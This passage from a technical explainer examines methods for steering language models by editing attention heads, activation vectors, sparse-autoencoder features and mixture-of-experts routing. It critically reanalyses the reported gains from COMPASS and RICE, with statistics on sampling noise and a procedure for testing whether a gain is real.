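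What this repaired was repetition. The original model ran to its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of its MATH-500 answers, repeating itself until the program cut it off. Yang and colleagues compared the edit with simply switching off the model's thinking mode, which requires no change to the weights:

| Test | Original | Thinking off | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.6% | 48.6% | 51.7% |
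| GSM8K | 13.7% | 58.1% | 67.6% |

The setting recovered 93% of the gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues then looked at the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the original model looped in all four attempts. They gave that model 32 new attempts at each problem, spread over eight changes to how it generates text, such as a higher temperature or a limit on thinking. Of the edited model's correct answers, 97.7% were to problems the original had now solved at least once. The edit did make the model more reliable. A single attempt by the edited model was right more often than one by the original under the best of the eight changes, by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K. But a majority vote over several attempts with thinking off, at no greater total length, did at least as well on both tests.

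According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), Takehi and colleagues had run a similar check themselves, trying the method on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. Its score barely changed. They concluded that editing weights could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not supply an ability the model lacked.

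## Adding a direction at selected heads

ThinkEdit removes a direction from what a head writes, but a researcher can also add one. Let h be a head's output on the current input, v a fixed vector chosen in advance, and α a strength:

- Multiplying: new output = g × h
- Adding: new output = h + α × v

Adding a direction v, scaled by α, changes a head's output by α × v on every input. Multiplying the output h by g changes it by (g − 1) × h, which varies with the input and is zero when h is zero.

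The two methods can give opposite results on the same question. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and a positive margin means "yes". One head usually pushes towards the right answer, but too weakly, and sometimes contributes nothing. The table compares doubling this head's output with adding a vector that shifts the margin by 0.5 towards "yes".

| Correct answer | Head's contribution | Unchanged margin | Head doubled | Vector added |
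|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.5 | −0.4 (wrong) | +0.1 (right) | +0.1 (right) |
| No | −0.5 | +0.2 (wrong) | −0.3 (right) | +0.7 (wrong) |
| Yes | 0 | −0.2 (wrong) | −0.2 (wrong) | +0.3 (right) |
| No | 0 | −0.3 (right) | −0.3 (right) | +0.2 (wrong) |

Doubling a head's output can only strengthen a signal that already follows the correct answer. The added vector has an effect even when the head produces no signal, but it favours "yes" regardless of the correct answer. Adding a fixed vector can therefore raise accuracy only if the same change helps on most questions, for example by correcting a bias, enforcing an answer format or getting the model to work through a problem before it answers.

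Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, combined the two methods. Each head has a trained scaling vector m and a trained offset a, and two gates between 0 and 1, s and t, that can switch either of them off:

new output = (1 + s × m) × h + t × a

With 200 training examples per dataset, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight common-sense tests from 53.7% to 70.6%, compared with 66.6% for LoRA. When Lai and colleagues separated the two parts, the offsets contributed more than the scaling. They suggest that offsets allow finer adjustments while scaling may distort the output. The offsets may also have contributed more because they taught the model the answer format. On WinoGrande, where every question has two options, their 1-billion-parameter model scored 2.45% before training and 49.33% after. Guessing would give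 50%, so the model had mostly learned to name one of the options. An offset is well suited to teaching a behavior that every question requires.

### Inference-time intervention

Adding vectors to activations has a precedent in word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the idea to attention heads in 2023, aiming to make a model's answers more truthful. Their method, inference-time intervention, trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to predict whether an answer is true. It then picks the heads with the most accurate probes and shifts those heads' outputs in the "true" direction as the model writes.

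A probe can accurately read information from a head's output that the rest of the model doesn't use. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applied the method to mathematics, with probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly. Steering the eight heads with the best probes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. On GSM8K, it raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points but lowered the accuracy of the other two models. These are the best results from a range of strengths, but the weakest strength was eight standard deviations of the head's output, so a smaller shift might have done less harm.

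### How COMPASS chooses its heads

COMPASS, published in October 2026, keeps the idea of a direction for each head but chooses heads by their effect on the first word of the answer. The method works as follows:

1. **Collect attempts.** The model answers training problems under a prompt that asks for a direct answer. Dutta and colleagues store every head's output at the last token of the prompt and grade the answers. For GSM8K and MATH, they keep 800 right attempts and 800 wrong ones.
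2. **Find a direction for each head.** If μ₊ is the head's average output before right answers and μ₋ its average before wrong ones, the direction is θ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.
3. **Set the scale.** Heads differ in how much their outputs vary, so the shift is α × σ × θ, where σ is the standard deviation of h · θ over the training problems. An α of 2 moves every selected head by two of its own standard deviations.
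4. **Describe a good opening.** For each token in the vocabulary, Δp is the share of right answers that begin with it minus the share of wrong answers that do.
5. **Score the heads.** The head's output matrix W_O converts one unit of the shift into a vector δ = W_O × σθ in the residual stream. The unembedding matrix W_U converts Δp into a target u = W_Uᵀ × Δp in the same space. The head's score is u · δ.

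The last step is easier to understand if we compute W_U × δ first. Ignoring normalisation, this product gives the change in every token's logit, and the score is the sum of these changes, each weighted by that token's Δp. If Δp is +0.4 for one token and −0.3 for another, a head that raises the first logit by 0.10 and lowers the second by 0.05 scores 0.04 + 0.015 = 0.055. Computing the score doesn't require an extra run of the model.

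Like the direct contribution d_c, this score leaves out how later layers respond to the change, so it isn't a fair way to compare early heads with late ones. Dutta and colleagues therefore add up the positive scores in each layer and consider only bands of layers near the end of the model, where the totals rise sharply. They choose the band and α on 300 separate questions, then steer the eight highest-scoring heads in the band. In the settings they show, the chosen band was the last layer in Llama, with an α of 15.66, and the last two layers in Qwen3, with an α of 25.53. These values shift the heads by about 16 and 26 standard deviations, far outside their normal range.

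Because δ is the same on every input, steering eight heads in one layer is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at that layer. The vector is built from the selected heads, but a researcher could add it without modifying any head. The output of a head in the last layer goes only to the final feed-forward block and the unembedding, so steering there can affect earlier layers only by changing the generated tokens that the model then processes as input.

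### What COMPASS gained

Dutta and colleagues compare COMPASS with unsteered direct answers and with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning step by step. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Direct answer | Heads with best probes | COMPASS | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
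| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K. The gains in its table are 16.9, 13.6 and 38.6 points, which average 23, or about 15 without Gemma's 38.6. Even the smallest gain is 179 more correct answers out of 1,319, many times the sampling error. Tidier formatting probably doesn't explain the gains, because whenever the automatic grader marks an answer wrong, a second call to the unsteered model extracts the final answer, which is then graded again.

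On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.8% for Qwen3 and from 68.4% to 79.8% for Gemma. Llama's accuracy rose only from 42.4% to 45.2%. That is a gain of 14 correct answers, and the sampling error for a single score is about 11 answers.

COMPASS used 20–70% fewer tokens than chain-of-thought prompting. On SVAMP, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, Qwen3 wrote 68 tokens per answer instead of 224. On MATH-500, Llama wrote 515 instead of 788, but its accuracy was 1.8 points lower. The steered answers were still longer than the direct ones. On GSM8K, they were about one and a half times as long in Llama and twice as long in the other two models.

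To test whether both the heads and the direction matter, Dutta and colleagues changed one at a time, using Llama on MATH-500:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Selected heads, correctness direction | 45.0% |
| Random heads in the same band, correctness direction | 41.1% |
| Selected heads, random direction | 39.7% |

These are the right two controls, but they were tested on Llama with MATH-500, the combination with the smallest gain (about 20 answers), so the comparison is less decisive than it would have been on Qwen3. Reversing the direction gave a clearer result, lowering Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 46.8% and Qwen3's on MATH-500 from 77.6% to 28.0%, both well below the unsteered scores.

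Steering fewer heads reduced the gain only gradually. On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.7% with eight heads, 80.4% with two and 75.1% with one, compared with 65.0% unsteered in that experiment. Dutta and colleagues conclude that a few heads account for most of the effect. The pattern would also appear if the steering only had to make one opening word the most probable, because a small push would be enough on many questions and each further push would change fewer of them.

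### What the gain consists of

The prompt for Llama ends with "Give me the answer directly", and the one for Qwen3 includes an instruction to give only the final answer, without any working or explanation. Under these prompts, right answers most often began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. This is probably because the model sometimes worked the problem out despite the instruction, starting with words such as "To find the total", and was right more often when it did. If so, the direction between right and wrong attempts would largely reflect the difference between working a problem out and stating an answer at once.

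One example in *COMPASS* is to find the total daily milk from 30 sheep, half of which give 1 kg each and half 2 kg each. Without steering, Llama directly answers 15 kg. With steering, it begins with "To find the total milk collected", computes 15 kg and 30 kg, and adds them to get 45 kg. Llama could already do each of these steps without steering, and it reaches the same answer with a chain-of-thought prompt.

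Dutta and colleagues agree that steering makes the model start deriving an answer instead of stating one, but their subtitle, *Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models*, suggests more. Heads in the last layer can help choose an opening word, but they probably act too late to do the arithmetic. Accuracy on GSM8K stays at or below the level that the same models reach when asked to reason, except in Llama, where it is 0.3 points higher. If the intervention made the models better at calculating, accuracy should be able to exceed that level.

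A simple way to test this explanation is to put "To" at the start of the answer and leave the activations alone. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran this test for a similar intervention in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector gave more than half of the improvement from training the whole model. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token. Appending "To" to each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

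In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector gave a smaller gain and mostly promoted "Step". Appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues point out that a last-layer vector continues to act after the first word, so it also disturbs the later ones. A vector trained for the second-to-last layer gave a larger gain without working through the opening. It did so partly by favouring words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

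Removing the ban on explanations is an easier way to get more correct answers than steering, and it works at least as well in most cases. COMPASS is more useful for saving tokens, but its savings are measured against standard evaluation prompts, one of which instructs Llama to lay out longer problems under numbered headings. A prompt that asks for brief working would be a fairer comparison.

### Transfer to GSM-Plus and HARP

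Dutta and colleagues reused the heads, directions and strengths from GSM8K unchanged on GSM-Plus, which contains 9,233 altered versions of GSM8K test questions. They likewise reused those from MATH on HARP, a set of 4,780 problems from US mathematics competitions.

| Model | GSM-Plus, direct | GSM-Plus, steered | HARP, direct | HARP, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4% | 71.1% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
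| Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 80.4% | 35.4% | 49.1% |

The gains aren't limited to the questions that produced the directions, and Dutta and colleagues conclude that the directions capture a property of the model. That property could be the tendency to start working a problem out, which helps on any calculation when the prompt discourages written reasoning. Llama's result on HARP fits this reading. Steering lengthened its answers from 366 to 750 tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by only 5.6 points, so these problems are mostly too hard for Llama even when it writes out its reasoning. A harder test of transfer would apply the same directions under a prompt that already allows explanations.

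### Style and flattery

If an added vector mainly changes how a model answers, it should be good at changing style. To find heads for this purpose, a researcher needs a score for whole replies, because no single token makes a reply verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, adapted activation patching to do this. They collect a model's replies to "Talk in prose" and "Talk in verse" versions of the same question. They then run the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its value from the verse prompt, and compute:

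score = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

Heads with the highest scores favour the whole verse reply most. For each of these heads, the intervention takes the difference between the head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, multiplies it by a strength from 1 to 10, and adds the result to the head's output.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this on models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 pairs of prompts per task. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, one prompt in each pair reads "I love this haiku" and the other "I hate this haiku". A larger model judged the replies, and a reply passed only if it got full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives the share of replies that passed, averaged over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads.

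| Behaviour | Model | Heads chosen by patching | Heads with best probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less flattery | Qwen1.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Less flattery | OLMo-2-13B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Less flattery | SOLAR-10.7B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verse | Qwen1.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Verse | OLMo-2-13B | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Verse | SOLAR-10.7B | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

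The averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the best setting with at most 5% of the heads passed at least 80% of the time. The same approach can make models refuse requests, though its success varies widely between models.

Choosing heads by patching clearly helped for verse when only a few heads received the vector, but steering could work without it. In the Qwen model, steering every head at strength 2 produced acceptable verse every time, though at strength 5 it did so only 4% of the time. For flattery, steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for complete success at some strengths. Choosing heads also mattered less when training optimised the vector. This agrees with *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), which found that optimised edits at random heads often work as well as edits at chosen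 ones.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ranked heads by the effect of removing them. Across all tasks, models and steering methods, steering these heads succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 40% for heads chosen by patching and 27% for heads chosen at random. This is direct evidence that the effect of removing a head can be a poor guide to whether steering it will work.

The high success rates were measured on the same prompts used to select the heads and derive the vectors. On new datasets, success fell to between 20% and 80% for verse, depending on the model, and to between 10% and 30% for flattery. The new flattery test measured whether a model agrees with opinions from people who present themselves as experts, a rather different task from criticising a haiku.

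### Emotion

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered heads and neurons together to make replies express one of six emotions. They first told Llama-3.2-3B to reply angrily, sadly and so on to 480 short descriptions of everyday events. For each emotion, they computed a difference vector by subtracting the average over all six emotions from the activations for that emotion. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one writes in the emotion's direction, and heads by how much removing them weakens it. The resulting "circuit" has about 560 heads and neurons spread over all layers. To steer the model, they removed the emotion instruction from the prompt and added the difference vector to these components at the prompt's last token.

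| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Vector added to the circuit | 99.65% | 66.2% |

These are the shares of replies to new events that a judge model accepted as having the intended emotion. In Llama, the circuit beat a plain instruction by about 20 replies out of 2,880. In Qwen, the circuit did much worse than the instruction even at double strength, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions, but the result for disgust doesn't fit that explanation well. In both models, though, adding the vector at selected components beat adding one to the whole residual stream.

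### Switching answers with groups of features

The last example changes facts instead of tone. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's residual stream as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Gemma 2 2B has an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each layer. Deng and colleagues link features in neighbouring layers if their activations over a prompt have a correlation above 0.9. They discard features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining groups often correspond to a concept, such as China, or to a relation, such as "capital city".

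The model answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital of China. If Deng and colleagues set the China group of features to zero and raise the Nigeria group, it answers "Abuja". If they replace the "capital" group with the "language" group, it answers "Chinese". Multiplying the Nigeria features would not work because they are typically at zero on a question about China, so the researchers instead set each feature to a chosen fraction of the highest activation they had seen for it. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

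| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs (past tense, synonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The failures on verbs suggest that some groups do not represent what their labels imply. When Deng and colleagues steered two past-tense questions towards "sink", the model answered "sought" and "slid", so the group may have represented words that begin with "s".

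Each successful intervention here replaces the correct answer to the question with one the researchers chose beforehand. To correct a real mistake this way, they would already need to know the right answer.

### Why tone is easier to control than correctness

A single vector can push replies to any question toward verse, but correct answers to different questions share no such vector. Tone also leaves the model more freedom, since thousands of different replies would count as angry while a sum has one right answer. The judge in the flattery experiment checked only whether the new reply pointed out more flaws than the old one, so a model that invented flaws would also pass.

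COMPASS avoided this difficulty because its prompts suppressed a habit that helps on almost every question, and steering could restore it. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer with no such habit to restore. They trained it to combine six numbers into a target, always writing out its search, including its wrong turns. Probes on its activations could predict whether an attempt would succeed. By the end of an attempt, they ranked a successful one above a failed one about 94% of the time. Steering along the probes' directions achieved almost nothing. At attention heads, the best results on 256 puzzles were five answers corrected and three or four broken. Even a vector trained to make correct final answers more likely did no better.

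Larger models show the same problem in other fields. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering along a shared correctness direction lowered accuracy on medical questions by 12.1 points. It changed 38% to 56% of the answers and moved many of them towards a single option, as one would expect when the same direction is applied to every question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering towards correct code repaired 4.04% of the faulty programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones. At those rates, steering would raise overall accuracy only for a model that gets fewer than about 22% of its programs right.

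These directions may partly reflect how easy a question is. Moving the activations for a hard question towards the average for easy ones could make the model behave as though it had the answer without supplying the missing step. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Removing an error direction repaired sign errors in mathematics, but copying in the average state from correct solutions did not. When the solutions were matched for sign, the copied state corrected 8 of 189 errors at one layer of a Llama model and none at another. An average over correct solutions contains little information about what a particular problem requires.

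Steering only when the model is wrong would help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested this on models whose answers a user had challenged. A vector made Qwen3-4B stand by its first answers, whether they were right or wrong. Applying the vector only where a classifier judged the first answer to be right gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy, although the classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. Applying it only where the first answer was actually right gained 6.9 points.

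## Telling a real gain from noise: experts in DeepSeek-R1

The amplification studies so far used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried amplification on DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They amplified two experts, using a method called RICE ("reinforcing cognitive experts"), and reported that the model's score rose from 73.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems a year, so each gain is three problems. The paper includes full tables, some of which weaken its main claim, so it is a good example for learning to tell a gain from noise.

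### Choosing experts by their link to thinking

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. In each layer, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. Wang and colleagues had the model answer the AIME 2024 problems and recorded which experts were active at every token. They then measured how closely each expert's activity is tied to the opening marker, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

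nPMI = log₂[(k/M) / (K/T)] / log₂(T/k)

Here M is the number of answers, each with one opening marker, and k is the number of those markers at which the expert is active. T is the total number of tokens, and K is the number at which the expert is active. The result is 1 if the expert and the marker only occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never coincide. For thirty answers of 9,219 tokens each, T is about 277,000. An expert active at all 30 markers scores 0.62 if it is active at 1,000 tokens overall, and 0.38 if it is active at one token in 32, the average rate when each token activates 8 of 256 experts.

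An expert's final score is its nPMI for the opening marker minus its nPMI for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively". The two highest-scoring experts were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29.

Like Akhtar's rule for choosing neurons, this rule relies only on correlation and doesn't test whether an expert helps. The opening marker is also always the same token, so an expert could score highly because it processes that token, without contributing to the reasoning that follows. Wang and colleagues themselves call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct.

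Whenever the router picks one of the two experts, RICE multiplies that expert's routing weight by g (64 in the main experiments), which has the same effect as multiplying its output by g. The eight routing weights normally add up to 1. If the expert's weight is 1/8, the multiplier raises it to 8 and the total to about 8.9, so the layer adds a much larger vector to the residual stream. The model probably tolerates this because the intervention applies only at tokens where the router picks the expert.

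### What three problems out of thirty can show

If a model answers a share p of n problems correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 73.3% on 30 problems has a standard error of 8.1 percentage points. The reported gain of 10 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of one of the two scores.

This comparison is a little unfair to RICE, because both versions of the model answered the same problems. A paired test uses only the problems on which the two versions differ. If the intervention has no effect, each changed answer is equally likely to get better or worse. Suppose that only three answers changed and all three improved. With no effect, the chance that all three would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

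That is the most favourable case for a net gain of three. If four answers improved and one got worse, p would rise to 0.38, and if five improved and two got worse, it would be 0.45. For p to fall below 0.05, at least six answers must change, and if only six change, they must all change in the same direction.

Amplifying experts is likely to correct some answers and make others wrong. *Dynamic Experts Search* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied how many experts a model uses for each token. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the model solved a substantially different set of problems.

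### The best of 45 settings

The AIME 2024 result has another problem, because Wang and colleagues used that test to choose the settings. They tried nine multipliers on the top one to five experts, and on two random experts for comparison. The table shows their percentages converted into correct answers out of 30. The unchanged model got 22 right.

| Multiplier | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | Two random |
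|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| 4 | 23 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| 8 | 23 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | – | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| 32 | 21 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| 64 | 24 | 25 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| 128 | 21 | 25 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| 256 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| 512 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The paper gives 1.7% for the cell marked with a dash, which is impossible with 30 problems.

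The random experts scored between 19 and 23, with a standard deviation of 1.4 problems. If none of the 25 settings with multipliers up to 32 had any effect, and their scores varied independently by the same amount, the best score would still be on average about two standard deviations, or 2.8 problems, above the mean. Picking the best setting would therefore produce nearly the whole reported gain by chance. The average score of the 24 usable settings in that range is 22.5, half a problem more than the unchanged model's.

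A second grid in the appendix suggests that 1.4 is not an overestimate of the noise, which it could be if large multipliers did real damage in the random column. For that grid, Wang and colleagues rescaled the eight routing weights to add up to 1 after the multiplication. An expert that starts with a weight of 1/8 ends up with 97% of the total at a multiplier of 256, and 99% at 512 or 1,024. These three settings are almost the same intervention, yet the model solved 20, 24 and 22 problems.

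The best argument for RICE is that the same two experts reached 25 at four different multipliers. Their column averages 23.9 across multipliers from 2 to 128, compared with 21.1 for random experts, so the gain doesn't come from a single lucky score. But theirs is also the best of five columns. All the scores come from the same 30 problems, which Wang and colleagues had also used to identify the experts, so only new problems can show whether the gain is real.

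### AIME 2025 as the held-out test

Wang and colleagues tested the same two experts and multiplier of 64 on AIME 2025, which they had not used to choose either. This is the right procedure, and the gain of three problems needs no correction for the grid search, but its p-value is still 0.25 at best.

They also repeated the whole method on Qwen3-235B, amplifying two of its experts. (The appendix lists expert 182 among that model's experts for mathematics, which cannot be right because each layer has only 128, so anyone repeating the experiment should use the pair given in the main text.) Qwen3-235B rose from 20 correct answers to 22 on AIME 2025 and scored 26 on AIME 2024 with or without the amplification. Pooling the two models' AIME 2025 results gives a net gain of five. If no answer got worse, p falls to 0.0625, which is suggestive. If one answer got worse in each model, p is 0.18. Pooling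 doesn't add any new problems, so it gives little evidence about whether the gain would hold on a different set of 30.

DeepSeek-R1 also scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 with two other methods, a prompt that told it to complete every idea and a decoding rule that discouraged words such as "Alternatively". The three methods are very different, yet the model solved exactly three more problems with each than it did unchanged. One possible explanation is that the unchanged model's 63.3% was an unlucky result.

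The benefit also depended on whether the routing weights were rescaled to add up to 1. With rescaling, amplifying the same experts by the same factor left the AIME 2025 score at 63.3%.

### Sixteen answers per problem

All these scores come from greedy decoding, with one answer per problem. The appendix also reports averages over 16 sampled answers per problem, which are much less noisy:

| Model and test | One answer, unchanged | One answer, amplified | 16 answers, unchanged | 16 answers, amplified |
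|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 73.3% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.1% |

On the held-out test, the gain disappears in both models. The small gains on AIME 2024 are well within the sampling error, which is at most about 3 points for the difference between two such averages. The chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts rose by 0.9 to 1.6 points in three of the four cases and fell by 1.4 points in the other. The amplified DeepSeek-R1 wrote slightly longer answers on both tests, although with greedy decoding its answers to AIME 2024 had been 10% shorter.

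Wang and colleagues suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect and that RICE works best with greedy decoding. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the unchanged models scored low with greedy decoding, which left more room for an apparent gain. On AIME 2025, the unchanged DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3% with greedy decoding but averaged 68.5% over 16 sampled answers. For Qwen3-235B, the gap was 16 points. Switching the unchanged Qwen3-235B from greedy decoding to sampling raised its score far more than amplifying experts did, and the amplified model with greedy decoding still scored 9.4 points below the unchanged model with sampling.

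Greedy decoding (sampling at a temperature of zero) doesn't remove the randomness either. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that a model's output can still vary between runs. In a long chain of reasoning, one different token can lead to a different answer.

### An average over four subjects

The paper also reports that the average score over four subjects rose from 73.4% to 75.6%. The mathematics score comes from AIME 2024, and the other three come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

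| Subject | Questions | Unchanged | Amplified | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30 | 73.3% | 83.3% | +10.0 |
| Physics | 86 | 91.9% | 89.5% | −2.4 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 49.5% | 50.4% | +0.9 |
| Biology | 19 | 79.0% | 79.0% | 0.0 |

The whole rise in the average score comes from the test that Wang and colleagues used to choose the settings. Without that test, the average falls by half a point. The average also gives 30 mathematics problems the same weight as 93 chemistry questions. Across all 228 questions, the amplified model got a net two more right: three more in mathematics, one more in chemistry and two fewer in physics.

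Experts chosen for a particular subject did no better overall. Amplifying the pair chosen on chemistry questions added three correct answers in chemistry and three in physics but lost two in biology. Amplifying the pair chosen on biology questions lost one in biology. On 50 general requests from the ArenaHard benchmark, the score rose from 91% to 92%, a difference of half a request.

### A procedure for testing a gain

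The weaknesses in this example suggest how to run a better test.

1. **Use separate data for choosing and testing.** If the set used for choosing is small, prefer a multiplier whose neighbours also do well to an isolated peak.
2. **Compare answers question by question.** Report how many went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, along with the totals.
3. **Sample several answers per question.** Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that single-run scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points with the random seed. They recommend at least ten runs. For one model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), averages over 8 answers still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on that test. With 32 answers, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points.
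4. **Give the unchanged model equal treatment.** Tune its prompt and temperature as carefully as the multiplier, and run both versions on the same hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw scores for one model differ by up to 8 points between computing clusters.
5. **Correct for every setting that reaches the test.** The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of settings. For 45 settings it becomes 0.0011, which requires at least 11 changed answers, all improvements. Holm's method is less strict, because it applies this threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. *CogRSI* (2026), a study of reasoning strategies, used it for its secondary hypotheses and registered all settings and hypotheses before producing any output.

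The number of questions needed depends on the size of the gain and on how many answers change. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the 0.05 level, the approximate number is:

n = 7.85 × s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single question. With one answer per question, s² is roughly the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 10% change, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 1,960 questions, and if 20% change, it takes about 3,900. Without pairing, detecting the same gain in a model that starts at 75% would take about 7,150. On a test with 200 questions, like the one used for MathNeuro, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 6 points when 10% of answers change.

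Sampling k answers per question reduces the number of questions, because then:

s² = τ² + 2v/k

The second term is the noise from sampling, in which v is divided by k. Here v is the average of p × (1 − p) across questions, where p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The first term, τ², reflects how much the true effect differs between questions, and more sampling cannot reduce it. The next table assumes a v of 0.1 and a true gain of 2 points.

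| Answers per question | Questions needed if the effect is the same on all | Questions needed if the effect varies by 10 points (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 4,100 |
| 4 | 980 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 250 | 440 |
| 64 | 60 | 260 |

The last column is the more realistic one, because strengthening particular experts probably helps on some problems and hurts on others. In that column, the number of problems needed never falls below about 200, however many answers the model gives. Thirty AIME problems are therefore too few to detect a 2-point gain, even with unlimited sampling.

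### Expert amplification in 2026

Two groups have since run RICE as a baseline for their own methods. They used smaller models and had less reason than its inventors to tune it carefully, so their results are not exact replications. But they tested it on many more questions.

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) applied the method to four models. The two models tested on AIME each solved two more problems on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, one gained nothing and the other solved about six fewer. The average score across the GPQA subjects fell by 1.5 to 15.5 points in three of the four models and rose by 1.1 points in the fourth.

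The one large gain was on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the average for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 69.8% to 82.1%. More than half of this gain came from chemistry, which rose from 50.2% to 78.0%. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the chemistry score to 79.8%, and the paper's new method raised it to 79.2%. Since all three methods reached nearly the same score, they may have fixed the same fault in the baseline, such as unfinished answers or answers the grader couldn't read.

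That new method, DSMoE, amplifies about 1% of a model's experts. It picks those that are often active in a subject and respond mainly to the tokens that matter most for predicting text in that subject. Do and colleagues report gains in every model and on every test. One of the larger gains, from 52.5% to 79.5% for GPT-OSS-20B on the 198 questions of GPQA, is far too large to be sampling error. But the amplified 20-billion-parameter model scored 7 points more than the amplified 120-billion-parameter one, which suggests that something other than scientific knowledge affected the scores.

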